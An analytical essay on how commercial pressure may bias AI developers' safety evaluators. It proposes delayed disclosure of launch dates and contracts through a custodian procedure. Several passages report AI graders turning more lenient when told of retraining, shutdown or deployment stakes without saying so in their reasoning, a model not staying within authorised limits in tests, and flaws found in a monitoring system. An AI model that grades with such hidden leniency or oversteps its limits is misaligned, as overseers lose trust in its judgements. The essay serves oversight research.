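Physicists may add a secret number to their result so that they cannot see whether a correction moves the answer towards the value they hope for. After they agree on the method, they remove the number and accept the result. In searches for a rare particle, they may instead hide the part of the data where the particle would appear until they have fixed the rules for selecting events.

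Blind analysis can work even when researchers know which answer they hope for. Physicists usually know what the theory predicts, and they may know what a discovery would do for their careers, but they can't tell which analysis choices would help produce the result they want. Parts of capability testing could work similarly. For example, before seeing what result each scoring rule would produce, evaluators can choose how to score runs in which the model cheats. Elicitation is harder to blind because evaluators need to see where a model is failing to help it do better.

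### Which evidence concerns timing

The next table lists what each study or procedure varies or controls, and when people learn it.

| Study or procedure | Information in question | When people learn it |
|---|---|---|
| Murrie and colleagues | Which side hired the expert | Before judging, in both groups |
| Moore and colleagues | Who hired the auditor or agent | Before judging, in all groups |
| Hróbjartsson and colleagues; Moustgaard and colleagues | Which treatment the patient received | Before judging, or not until afterwards if at all |
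| Linear sequential unmasking | The suspect's sample and details of the case | After recording the evidence |
| Blind analysis | The result | After fixing the method |
| Saccardo and Serra-Garcia | Which product carried the commission | Before or after the evidence, depending on the group |

Only Saccardo and Serra-Garcia compared people who learned of an incentive early with people who learned of it late. Their professionals were online participants who said they worked in finance, insurance or law. None of the studies of verified professionals made that comparison, so there is no direct evidence of the order effect among experts doing their own work.

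The medical trials still provide indirect support. A blinded assessor who has submitted a rating can learn the patient's treatment the next day without affecting that rating. If hiding information reduces bias, hiding it temporarily should work as well as hiding it permanently, because the evaluator lacks the information when making the judgement either way. This holds provided that the evaluator records the judgement before learning the information and cannot quietly change it afterwards.

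Medical blinding also prevents assessors from acting on a preference, which hiding a contract from an AI evaluator would not do. A blinded assessor may badly want the new treatment to succeed, but cannot favour it without knowing which patients received it. Internal evaluators who don't know about the contract still know they work for the developer. They are in much the same position as the experts in Murrie's experiment, who showed bias knowing only which side they were on.

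## What is known about AI developers' own evaluators

No published study appears to have tested whether evaluators at an AI developer judge a model differently when they learn the commercial stakes early instead of late. A developer may have run such a trial privately. The public case for late disclosure at AI companies therefore relies on experiments with other people and on events at the companies that have several possible explanations.

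Some writers treat the bias of internal evaluators as established. Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, write that developers design evaluations to confirm that a model is ready to launch rather than to find as many failures as possible. The claim is plausible, but they do not test it. They rely on a list of harms to users of different ages and the example of industries such as aviation, where regulators don't accept a manufacturer's own assurance that an aircraft is safe.

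### AI graders and the consequences of a score

The closest thing to a direct test, *Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026), used AI models in place of human evaluators. Developers often have one model grade another's answers because human graders are slow and expensive. In the study, three AI models graded 1,520 answers, which ranged from safe to openly harmful. Each model graded every answer as safe or unsafe under four sets of instructions. One set was neutral, and each of the others added a sentence about a different consequence for the evaluated model: retraining or permanent shutdown if it scored low, or deployment to millions of users if it scored high.

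The next table shows how often each grader flagged borderline harmful answers as unsafe, for one of the three collections of questions.

| Grader | Neutral | Retraining | Shutdown | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 38.7% | 32.7% | 33.4% | 34.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 33.1% | 26.0% | 30.8% | 23.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38.7% | 32.7% | 33.4% | 31.4% |

All three graders became more lenient whichever sentence they received. The largest change came from DeepSeek-R1, which flagged about 50 of the 150 borderline answers under neutral instructions and about 35 when high scores would earn deployment. Gupta and colleagues had expected the deployment sentence to make graders stricter. (Their abstract links the largest drop to retraining or shutdown, but their detailed results place it under deployment.)

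The 10-point drop probably overstates the typical effect. It is the largest of 72 comparisons, and DeepSeek-R1 was the only grader whose settings added randomness to its answers. Gupta and colleagues found that 58 of the 72 comparisons showed leniency or no change, and put the probability of this happening by chance below 0.001. This overall significance test is weaker than it looks, because it counts "no change" as leniency and treats comparisons that share the same answers as independent. The drop in all nine comparisons in the table is stronger evidence, although each grader's three results share a single baseline.

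The pattern was less consistent for openly harmful answers, and graders flagged more of them in only two of nine comparisons. As in the lottery experiments, stakes seem to have mattered most where there was room for interpretation.

The team also searched DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning in 4,560 judgements and found no mention of the consequences. A reviewer who relied on that reasoning to detect the bias would probably have missed it.

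These results are weak evidence about human employees, since an AI grader has no salary or shares. The team also varied whether it told graders the stakes, but not when it told them. The experiment is relevant to developers that use AI graders, who can easily fix the problem by leaving any mention of the launch out of the instructions.

### Reports of shortened testing

In 2024, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed safety testing of GPT-4o into one week. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*, three people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that safety staff felt pressure to speed up a new testing protocol for catastrophic risks. OpenAI's leaders had set a May launch date, and the company had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began. One source said, "We basically failed at the process."

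OpenAI rejected the criticism. Lindsey Held, a spokesperson, said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful, according to the Sun Journal. An anonymous member of the preparedness team, which tests for the most serious dangers, said a week was enough to complete the tests. Futurism reports that this person credited the team's earlier "dry runs". The Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week* also reported that the team member acknowledged the compressed schedule and said OpenAI was rethinking its whole approach.

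The problem may predate GPT-4o. William Saunders, a research engineer who left OpenAI in February, before the launch, described a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates.

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had once allowed months for safety testing but now gave only days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter and said that the shorter schedule applied to outside groups as well as staff, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* puts the testing time at less than a week in some cases, compared with six months for GPT-4. When another journalist asked about the report, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the company's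 updated Preparedness Framework.

The comparison with GPT-4 may exaggerate the decline. A team that has already built its tests can rerun them faster, and a new model may differ only slightly from one the team has already tested. But a current tester quoted by City AM called the shorter schedule "reckless" and thought the company should be taking more care as its models improved.

These reports are good evidence that commercial schedules affect testing. They are much weaker evidence that evaluators' judgements are biased, because a short test can produce a favourable result even if every evaluator is impartial. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) explains that outside evaluators with little time can use basic prompting to find obvious problems, whereas a longer period lets them design, adapt and debug their tests. Employees face the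 same constraint. If it takes three weeks of elicitation to reveal what a model can do, an honest team that has only one week will understate the danger.

Disclosing the launch date later would not have given the GPT-4o team more time for testing. It might have made things worse, because staff who did not know the date could not have objected that it left too little time. Anthropic once finished an evaluation three days late to improve the elicitation, so knowing a deadline does not always lead evaluators to stop early.

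### When outsiders find more danger

If commercial stakes bias a developer's evaluators, outside evaluators should tend to find more danger in the same models. METR's two disagreements with Anthropic over automated AI research, in May and November 2026, may be examples.

An outsider might reach a different conclusion for reasons unrelated to money. METR specialises in measuring AI research ability, and by November it could draw on newer models and more data than Anthropic had in the summer. Insiders may also overlook problems because of what Williams and Scurrell call the "familiarity blind spot": internal testers, mostly adult technical professionals, look for the failures that people like themselves can imagine. Williams and Scurrell were writing about harms to children and older people, but a team of programmers could also misjudge what a novice in a biology laboratory would find helpful,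 and hiding a contract would not correct that.

Outside evaluators do not always find more danger than developers do. METR agreed with OpenAI that GPT-5.6 Sol had not reached the Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. Disagreements attract more attention than agreements, so an informative comparison would need to include every model that both the developer and an outsider had tested under similar conditions. Even a consistent gap between their findings would show only that employees and outsiders differ. If all the employees had learned the launch date before testing, the gap would not show whether learning it afterwards would have changed their conclusions.

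### Unfavourable findings by developers

Developers also publish results that cost them money. In September 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, which committed the company to stronger safeguards and drew attention to the danger of its product. Later that month, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (Reuters, 2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits during internal tests. In November, Anthropic also warned prospective investors about its threshold for automated AI research.

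These decisions are evidence that internal evaluation does not always clear a model for release, but each needs qualification. A Critical rating also signals to customers that a model is unusually powerful, and OpenAI released Astra anyway, so the net commercial cost is uncertain. The GPT-6.1 tests examined the model's behavior rather than whether it crossed a capability threshold, and the public learned the result from the press. Anthropic had a legal reason to warn investors about anything that might later restrict its business.

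Bias makes favourable findings more common but not universal. Even in the lottery choice where the right answer took work to find, 47 per cent of advisors who knew about the commission from the start recommended the better lottery. A developer with biased evaluators would therefore still publish some unfavourable results, especially when the danger was too obvious to explain away. If Astra could plainly break into well-protected systems, its evaluators had little to interpret, so the timing of disclosure would not have mattered much.

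Shortened tests and unfavourable findings are also limited as evidence about timing because they don't show when each evaluator learned of the stakes, or what the same evaluator would have concluded if they had learned of them at a different point. The GPT-4o invitations are the closest evidence, because they suggest that staff knew about the launch before testing, but there was no comparable group that learned of it later.

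### Which stakes a company could withhold

Evaluators employed by a company always know about their own salaries and shares, so the company could withhold from them only the stakes specific to one model, such as its launch date and the contracts that depend on it.

Launch dates are hard to hide from a developer's own evaluators. The company has to plan computing power, marketing and customer support around them, and employees in those departments talk to the evaluators. Evaluators can also guess from the testing schedule that a launch is close, for example if a manager gives them one week and cannot extend it. The guess is easier if the last few models all came out within days of their tests.

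Contracts are easier to withhold from evaluators than launch dates, because fewer people need to know about them. With late disclosure, an evaluator could guess the launch month without knowing that a government department has made a large order conditional on it. The advice experiments did not test whether such partial ignorance reduces bias.

A developer could find out how much its evaluators already know by asking them, after each test, which dates, contracts and targets they had heard about and when. If most of them had learned everything in the first week, the company would have to change how its departments share information before late disclosure could work. The answers would test whether a company can keep evaluators uninformed until they record a judgement, but would not measure bias.

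### Bias that outlasts the incentive

An evaluator who hears nothing about the current launch may still be influenced by previous ones. Chen and Gesche's working paper *Persistent bias in advice-giving* (2016, revised 2017) tested whether a single bonus still affects advice after the bonus is gone.

Participants advised a client on three risky investments. Option A was so risky that few people should have wanted it. Some advisors could earn a small bonus by recommending A, while a control group was offered no bonus. Everyone then chose an investment for themselves and advised a second client, with no bonus for anyone.

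According to *Removing Commissions Does not Restore Impartial Advice* (2016), Chen and Gesche's summary for an Oxford law blog, more than half of the advisors with the bonus recommended A to the first client, while almost nobody in the control group did. After the bonus was gone, 30 per cent of the bonus group still recommended A to the second client. The bonus group was also almost three times as likely as the control group to choose A for themselves, which slightly less than 10 per cent of the control group did. According to the abstract of the 2017 revision, the bonus group chose or recommended A up to six times as often as the control group.

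Chen and Gesche suggest that the advisors were protecting their self-image. Advisors who switched to a safer option as soon as the bonus disappeared would have to admit that the bonus had influenced them. If they keep recommending A, they can still see their first recommendation as honest. The advisors' own choices support this explanation, because those who knew A was bad would have had no reason to pick it for themselves.

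An evaluator's early decisions could have the same effect. Suppose that, under pressure to launch, an evaluator decides that a model's poor planning makes it safe. If the next model has the same weakness, calling it dangerous would cast doubt on the first decision, so the evaluator may repeat the favourable judgement even if it knows nothing about the new launch. Evaluations often refer back to earlier ones. Anthropic's finding on new weapons for Claude Opus 5.5 relied on weaknesses that Anthropic had already considered disqualifying in Claude Mythos 5.1.

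Late disclosure might still help an experienced evaluator. In Chen and Gesche's experiment, the share recommending A fell from more than half to 30 per cent once the bonus was removed, so at least two-fifths of the effect disappeared. The second client faced the same three options as the first, so any change of mind was obvious. An evaluator testing for a new capability or using new tasks has less of a past position to defend.

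Years of bonuses could bias evaluators more than a single bonus. Chen and Gesche suggest that financial advisors who have earned commissions throughout their careers might not change their advice when a regulator bans commissions, but their experiment involved only one paid recommendation. Evaluators may also differ from financial advisors because evaluators sometimes learn that they were wrong, for instance when users discover a dangerous ability after release. On balance, late disclosure should help new evaluators more than experienced ones, so a company may gain less from it if it waits to adopt it until its staff have approved many models.

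### An experiment with real evaluators

An experiment could measure the order effect among evaluators directly. It could work as follows:

1. The researchers collect transcripts, logs and scores from completed capability tests, including several models close to a threshold, and remove the models' names.
2. They randomly assign evaluators to an early or a late group. Everyone receives the same records and the same written threshold.
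3. The early group reads about a launch date and a large contract before seeing the records. The late group studies the records first, writes down a provisional judgement, and only then reads about the launch and the contract.
4. Everyone gives a final judgement on whether the model is below the threshold, and states how confident they are.
5. The researchers compare the share of favourable judgements in the two groups.

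The late group's provisional judgement would show what evaluators conclude without knowing the test-specific stakes, and its final judgement would show whether they change their minds once they know them. A developer's employees already know that a favourable result helps their employer, so the experiment would also show whether hiding only the date and the contract makes a difference.

The test would capture only bias in how people score and interpret results. Because the researchers supply the records, evaluators could not stop elicitation early or choose easier tasks. A separate experiment could give teams the same model and measure how long they keep trying to draw out its abilities, but that would cost much more.

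The number of participants depends on the size of the effect. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference at the 5 per cent significance level, a standard approximation for the number needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of favourable judgements in the early and late groups. The table shows the formula's results for the gaps found in the advice experiments.

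| Experiment | Gap between early and late groups | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| Gneezy and colleagues, laboratory | 28.5 points | About 45 |
| Saccardo and Serra-Garcia, NoChoice | 17 points | About 109 |
| Gneezy and colleagues, online | 11 points | About 200 |

The experiment would therefore need between 90 and 400 evaluators. Planning for the higher end is safer because first estimates of an effect are often too large. Few developers are likely to have that many evaluators. Anthropic surveyed 16 people about Claude Opus 4.6, and a dozen or so experts rated Claude Mythos Preview. These numbers are not counts of Anthropic's evaluation staff, but they give an idea of how few people's judgement can inform a finding. With 16 evaluators split into two groups of eight, the experiment would have only about a one-in-five chance of detecting even an effect as large as the one in the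 laboratory, so finding no difference would be weak evidence that there is no effect.

Asking each evaluator to judge several models would help, but only up to a point, because one person's judgements tend to resemble each other. If m evaluators each judge k models, and the correlation between one person's judgements is ρ, they provide about as much information as this number of independent people:

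mk / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Assuming an illustrative correlation of 0.2, a group of eight evaluators who each judge 20 models provides as much information as about 33 people. That number cannot exceed 40, however many models they judge, so one company with 16 evaluators, split into two groups of eight, could not reach the 45 per group needed to detect the laboratory effect. Three such companies together could form two groups of 24. If each evaluator judged only ten models, each group would provide as much information as about 86 people, which is enough to detect the laboratory effect but not the two smaller effects.

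Alternatively, each evaluator could judge some models with early disclosure and others with late disclosure. This removes much of the variation between evaluators, such as differences in strictness. Each model would need its own launch date and contract, since evaluators cannot forget the details they learned for an earlier model.

Conversations between colleagues could spoil the experiment. If three in ten members of the late group heard about the contract before reading the records, and then behaved like the early group, a 28.5-point effect would shrink to about 20 points. The researchers would then need roughly 95 people in each group instead of 45. Testing everyone on the same day would reduce the risk.

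The stakes also have to be believable. Evaluators may not care about an invented contract for a model released a year ago, while deceiving them about a real launch could damage their trust in management. A developer could avoid both problems by using a real contract for a forthcoming model and having a second team, which knows about neither the contract nor the experiment, make the official judgement. But a small company may have no one to spare who can judge the model and has not yet heard about the contract.

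## How a test can be arranged so that commercial information comes late

A developer can change how it runs its own tests without waiting for that experiment. *Self-Deception Can Guide Financial Advice* (Kish, 2020) reports two remedies suggested by Silvia Saccardo, who worked on both the lottery and the product experiments: telling advisors about their commission later, and leaving them less room for judgement.

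The procedure below applies both ideas to a dangerous-capability test. It is derived from the experiments and is not an existing standard, though some evaluators already follow parts of it.

1. Before the model is ready, the evaluators write down the tasks, the elicitation budget, the scoring rules and the results that would count as crossing the threshold. They give a dated copy to someone outside the team.
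2. The company separates the people who test from the people who plan the launch. It appoints a custodian to control what passes between them.
3. The custodian gives the evaluators the technical facts they need, such as who will have access to the model and which safeguards will apply, and holds back the commercial ones.
4. The evaluators run the test and score it.
5. A second scorer, who knows neither which model produced the answers nor what depends on them, rescores a random sample.
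6. Each evaluator records a dated judgement on whether the model has crossed the threshold, with a level of confidence.
7. The custodian releases the commercial information.
8. The evaluators may still change their judgement, but they log every change with its date and reason. Whoever decides on the release receives the first judgement, the final one and the log.

The evaluators eventually receive the commercial information because they may spot something in it that the custodian should have given them earlier. They would probably learn the information after the launch anyway.

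| Stage | Evaluators | Second scorer | Custodian | Launch planners and decision-maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing the method | Method, intended users, safeguards | Scoring rules | Method and commercial stakes | Commercial stakes and the date results are due |
| Testing and scoring | Results as they arrive | Unlabelled answers | No change | No results |
| First judgement | All results, including the rescoring | No change | Recorded judgements | No results |
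| Release of commercial information | Commercial stakes | No change | No change | No results |
| Decision | Everything | No change | Everything | Both judgements and the log |

The launch planners see no results until the end, so they cannot argue with a score while the evaluators are still interpreting it. The exception is an urgent danger, which the evaluators should report immediately.

### Fixing the method in advance

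The UK government's AI Security Institute already does much of the first step. According to its October 2024 post *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, staff design, review and approve their experiments before they set up a new model for testing. They also draft the report beforehand, including the kind of headline claims they expect to make. The institute does this mainly because a launch is often close and leaves little time for checking. Working in this order also prevents anyone from fitting a scoring rule to the results.

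Evaluators can commit to a test protocol even before the model is released. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026), researchers first tried their protocol on 14 existing models. (P-hacking means trying different analyses until one gives the desired result.) They registered the final version on 25 March 2026, along with a rule for which future models would qualify, and then ran it on six models released later. A developer could similarly adjust its tests on its current model and freeze them before the next one finishes training, when it is hard to predict which scoring rule will suit the company.

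Evaluators also need to prevent unrecorded changes to the plan. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) describes a team that locked its prompts, pass and fail criteria, and scoring scripts before collecting any data. The team kept the plan in a system that records every edit, and the team leaves the original file unchanged even if it later finds a flaw in a criterion. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting evaluations, includes a question about whether a public or timestamped plan existed before the developers finished building the test.

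Publishing the full plan for a biology test could help people who want to misuse a model. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, asks companies to state which results would have changed their conclusion, and whether they registered beforehand how they would interpret the results, either publicly or with a credible third party. The third-party option lets a company register its plan without publishing it. In an invented example, a company tells the British and American government institutes that it will raise a model's risk level if at least three of five conditions hold, one of which is that the model improves novices' performance by at least 30 percentage points.

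A third party who reads the plan can also object if the company sets a limit that no model could plausibly reach. Without one, the company could follow its plan faithfully and still have made the test easy to pass.

A test plan can leave room for surprises, which fixed rules are often criticized for missing. Anthropic abandoned some of its own fixed rules partly for that reason. The AI Security Institute sets its approach to elicitation in advance but leaves the final prompts and settings open. A developer could, for example, set aside 200 hours of staff time and 50 attempts per task, let the evaluators try any prompt they liked, and require them to use all the time and attempts before recording a failure.

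Extra elicitation can also make a model look more capable than it is if evaluators keep adjusting their prompts to the tasks they later score. The institute therefore uses separate tasks for elicitation and scoring.

Evaluators should report any unexpected sign of danger, whether or not the plan mentions it. The company could require a second person to approve any unplanned change that makes the model look safer. This makes the test deliberately cautious, so it will produce more false alarms. These are acceptable when the alternative is missing a severe danger, but the company should acknowledge them in the plan.

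### Deciding what the evaluators need to know

Evaluators who know too little about a launch will test the wrong thing. The AI Security Institute asks developers which safeguards they plan to use, which elicitation techniques work best, and what their own tests have found. It also wants prompts to match the person who might misuse the model, so a test of the danger from novices uses questions a novice would ask.

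The custodian can sort most facts by asking whether the test would need to change if the fact were different. If the company plans to offer the model to the public instead of to 50 vetted hospitals, the evaluators have to consider many more kinds of user. But if the hospitals are paying twice as much as expected, the tasks and the scoring should stay the same.

| Information | Effect on the test | When evaluators receive it |
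|---|---|---|
| Who will have access, and with what tools | Determines which misuse to simulate | At the start |
| Planned safeguards | Determines which versions of the model to test | At the start |
| Date when results are due | Limits the time for elicitation | At the start |
| Results of an earlier test by another team | Help to find faults, but may influence the new scores | After the first judgement, unless the test breaks |
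| Launch date | None, if the testing time is fixed | After the first judgement |
| Contract values, revenue targets and bonuses | None | After the first judgement |

When a document mixes the two kinds of information, the custodian has to rewrite it. A contract might become "a government laboratory will use the model with its own robotic equipment", without the price or the customer's name. The evaluators can ask for more, and the custodian logs each request and answer. If an important technical fact emerges only when the custodian releases the commercial information, the company should reopen the test. This staged release resembles a procedure that some forensic laboratories use.

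Launch dates are harder to classify because evaluators need to be able to object when they have too little time. The company can deal with this by writing a minimum testing period into the plan and making the launch planners work around it. The AI Security Institute estimates that automated tests take one to two weeks, including checking and reporting, and that the most thorough tests, which use expert attackers or human volunteers, can take several weeks. If the evaluators need longer, they can ask the custodian for an extension without hearing what the delay would cost the company. Shortening the minimum period to protect a launch date will damage the test whether or not the evaluators know the reason.

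As the experiment with third parties suggests, the custodian should not gain from a favourable result. A lawyer with a fixed salary would be better than a product manager, and an outside auditor might be better still.

Leaks are likely, especially in a small company. The AI Security Institute limits them by giving information only to named groups of staff who need it, and by using code names for each main developer and each test. It does this for security, but a developer could use the same methods to keep its sales plans from its evaluators. An evaluator who hears about a contract anyway should write down what they heard and when. The company should not punish this, or people will keep quiet. The custodian can then pass any borderline scoring to a colleague who has not heard about the contract.

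### Recording the first judgement

Late disclosure would achieve much less if the company collected only a final recommendation, because many advisors who saw the evidence before learning which option paid them still recommended that option. The company could not tell whether an evaluator had found the model safe or had called it safe because of hearing about a customer.

A dated record shows what the evaluator believed before there was a contract to consider. If the evaluator's later judgement differs, the decision-maker can ask why it changed.

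The lottery experiments cannot show how much a written record adds because, as Kish explains, the researchers did not ask advisors to state their evaluation aloud or in writing. A record might make evaluators less willing to give way, but it might also make them defend a first judgement they should revise, so the procedure allows changes as long as there is a reason. A record is also unlikely to remove the bias that comes from knowing one's employer, which persisted among auditors who worked out their own answer first.

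Evaluators should state how confident they are. Otherwise, one who is 55 per cent sure that a model is below the threshold would write the same thing as one who is 95 per cent sure. The company can also use these figures to check its own log for bias. Learning the value of a contract should not change anyone's confidence, because it is not evidence about what a model can do. New technical evidence may change it, but there is no obvious reason for that evidence to favour release nearly every time, so if the logged changes do, they may reflect bias.

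Suppose the evaluators' average confidence changed after the release of commercial information in ten separate tests, and moved towards a favourable result in nine of them. If both directions were equally likely, the probability of nine or more moves towards a favourable result would be:

(10 + 1) / 2¹⁰ = 11 / 1,024 ≈ 0.011

A result with about a 1 per cent probability of arising by chance would be a good reason to investigate. The company could learn very little from three tests, because the probability that all three would move in the chosen direction by chance is one in eight. The company also has to count tests rather than people, since colleagues who worked on the same test will have influenced each other.

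Some of this information could go into public reports. McCaslin and colleagues want developers to report how much time staff had to interpret the results, and to describe any notable disagreements. Their criteria do not cover when staff learned of the commercial stakes, but a developer could add that date in one sentence.

### An ambiguous biology test two weeks before a launch

Suppose a company wants to know whether its new model can help novices with dangerous laboratory work. The written plan contains 60 tasks, and an expert decides whether each protocol the model produces would work. The model is below the threshold if fewer than 30 per cent of the protocols would work, and has crossed it if more than 50 per cent would. A result from 30 to 50 per cent is ambiguous, and the company must use its stronger safeguards until more testing settles whether the model has crossed the threshold.

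An AI model is due to launch in two weeks, and a drug company has promised a large order if the model arrives on time. The evaluators know that the public will use the model through a chat service that filters biology questions, and that their results are due on Friday. They have not heard about the launch date or the order.

The first scorer judges 24 protocols workable, or 40 per cent. With only 60 tasks, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 29 to 53 per cent, which includes both limits.

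The second scorer receives 20 of these protocols without labels. The custodian has mixed them with protocols from an older model and from human volunteers, so the scorer cannot easily guess which are new. The second scorer accepts three of the 20 that the first rejected, and they agree on the rest. Three disagreements would all go in the same direction a quarter of the time by chance, so this is weak evidence that the first scorer was too strict. But the plan requires a full rescoring here, and the extra work is minor compared with the harm a mistake could do.

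The scorers disagree about nine of the 60 protocols, and the second scorer is more generous in eight of those nine. If neither scorer were stricter than the other, a split at least that uneven would occur about 4 per cent of the time. A third expert, who also works without labels, accepts five of the eight and rejects the ninth, which raises the total accepted to 28, or 47 per cent.

On Friday the lead evaluator records that the result is ambiguous under the rule and that she is 65 per cent confident the model gives novices meaningful help. The custodian then tells the team about the launch and the order.

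On Monday one of the evaluators proposes dropping six tasks because standard textbooks contain the answers. The argument is reasonable, since a model that repeats a textbook adds little to what a novice could already find, but nobody made it before the team heard about the order. The custodian therefore asks the second scorer, who still knows nothing about the results or the launch, which of the 60 tasks a novice could complete with a textbook. The scorer names four. The model had succeeded at all four, so dropping them lowers its score to 24 out of 56, or 43 per cent. The lead evaluator lowers her confidence to 60 per cent and logs the reason.

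The result is still ambiguous, so the company has to launch with the stronger safeguards or wait. The extra scoring took two days, a significant delay so close to a launch, though the company could shorten it by booking the experts in advance. If the evaluators had known about the order from the start and had no written plan, someone might have excluded all six tasks on the first day. That would have looked like an ordinary choice of tasks, and readers of the report could not have told whether the order had influenced it.

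### When the grader is an AI model

A developer may use an AI model as its first scorer. An AI grader is easier to blind than a person because it has no information about the launch unless the developer's instructions or files mention it. Gupta and colleagues found that AI graders were more lenient when their instructions mentioned consequences, but the effect is smaller and less consistent than the paper's summary suggests.

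They report that each sentence about consequences lowered the share of answers flagged as unsafe by an average of 2.2 to 3.5 percentage points across two collections of questions. Their detailed results for the same collections give averages of only 0.3 to 2.6 points. All nine averages still show more lenient grading, but most of the effect comes from one collection. In the other, graders became more lenient towards borderline answers in five of nine comparisons, stricter in three, and did not change in one.

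The neutral instructions were a single sentence telling the model that it was a helpful assistant. The others added a passage headed "important context", which described a safety programme, an audit or a deployment decision. Any official-sounding addition might have had some effect, even one that did not mention consequences. A developer could test this on its own grader by comparing a sentence about the launch with an equally long sentence about something irrelevant, such as the format of the report.

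Chance variation makes small shifts harder to interpret. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reports that 21.2 per cent of a grader's individual outcomes changed when researchers repeated an identical comparison of two models. The overall score moved by only 0.5 to 1.2 points because many of the changes cancelled out. The two models were chosen to be closely matched, so the rate would probably be lower when one model is clearly better. Classifying answers as safe or unsafe may also be more or less stable than comparing them. Even so, a developer should run its grader several times before treating a disagreement with a human scorer as a sign of bias.

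Other irrelevant details can influence AI graders. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) tested cues about an answer's source, date and author. Graders often changed their verdicts without mentioning the cue, especially when judging creative writing, although cues about ethnicity had little effect. The developer should therefore remove the model's name, the date and any mention of the launch from the answers.

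Developers should also ask a grader for its reasons before its score. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports that a grader that has to give its score first tends to invent reasons to justify it. The paper also reports that AI graders could be too generous to computer code that looked tidy but contained serious faults. In one case the grader gave 4 out of 5 and a human gave 2. Too much generosity towards a dangerous protocol would make a model look more capable, while in a safety review it would hide a problem, so a developer cannot assume that an AI grader's errors are on the cautious side.

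Human scorers therefore remain useful. The AI Security Institute calibrates its AI graders against scores from human experts, and a developer could calibrate its own graders against scores from the second scorer in the procedure.

### The wrong of concealment

Withholding information from people can wrong them even if it improves their judgement. In January 2025, for example, a dispute arose over FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems for testing AI models, because people who had worked on it learned too late who the work was for.

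Epoch AI, a research organisation, paid mathematicians to write the FrontierMath problems. It announced FrontierMath in November 2024 but did not publicly acknowledge OpenAI's support until 20 December, the day OpenAI announced its model o3. *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, revealed that many of the mathematicians had not known about OpenAI's involvement. Meyer (2025) covered the dispute for Fortune on 21 January in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*.

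According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems. It could see the problems and solutions, except the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch was still finalising. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI said that OpenAI had promised not to train its models on the material, but The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* noted that the agreement was only verbal. When a commenter on the LessWrong post urged Epoch to get the promise in writing, one of the contributors replied that even a written promise would not be very reassuring, since it was unclear how anyone could check that OpenAI had kept it.

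Besiroglu apologised and wrote that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing its funder until around the o3 launch. Epoch had told some mathematicians that an AI laboratory was funding the work, but it had not told all of them or named the company. It later acknowledged that the contract had never stopped it from telling contributors that the sponsor was an AI company.

Another commenter accepted that Epoch had taken OpenAI's money and given it the solutions, but objected to the secrecy, because some people would not have taken part if they had known. Others feared that OpenAI could use the problems to measure small improvements during development, and so build more capable models sooner. A mathematician who wanted to help the public track dangerous progress might reasonably have refused to help with that, but the contributors found out only after they had done the work.

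The secrecy around FrontierMath protected a company's confidential business and was not intended to reduce bias in the mathematicians' work. But a developer that delays commercial information could wrong its evaluators in the same way if it withholds facts that could affect whether they agree to take part. Evaluators should know from the start who is paying them, who will own the tests, and whether the developer may use them to improve its models. The custodian can hold back the value of a contract because that figure would seldom give someone who has agreed to test the model a reason to refuse.

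Consent also requires the company to tell evaluators that it will withhold information. Before the test, it should describe the kinds of information, who holds it and when the evaluators will receive it. An evaluator who objects to these terms should be able to decline without damaging their career. Afterwards, the custodian can give the evaluators a list of everything withheld so they can check whether the company kept its word.

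Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part. Epoch AI's *Our funding* now also lists donations with dates and amounts, including $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026. A developer has less freedom to publish its customers' contracts, but it can publish its rules for withholding them.

Those rules have to apply to every test, including tests of models with no launch date and no waiting customer. If the company appointed a custodian only when a large contract was at stake, the evaluators would learn of the contract from the appointment.

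## What outside evaluators add, and what can compromise them

Employees know about their own salary and shares even when other information is disclosed to them late. Outside evaluators don't have that stake in the developer, and they can find faults that its staff have missed. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems in the summer of 2026. OpenAI told the evaluators it had fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

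Outside evaluators can also have conflicts of interest. Some depend on fees from the developer, and almost all depend on its permission to see unreleased models.

### The parts of independence

An evaluator can be independent of the developer in funding, employment, access, choice of method and publication, and may be independent in some of these ways but not others.

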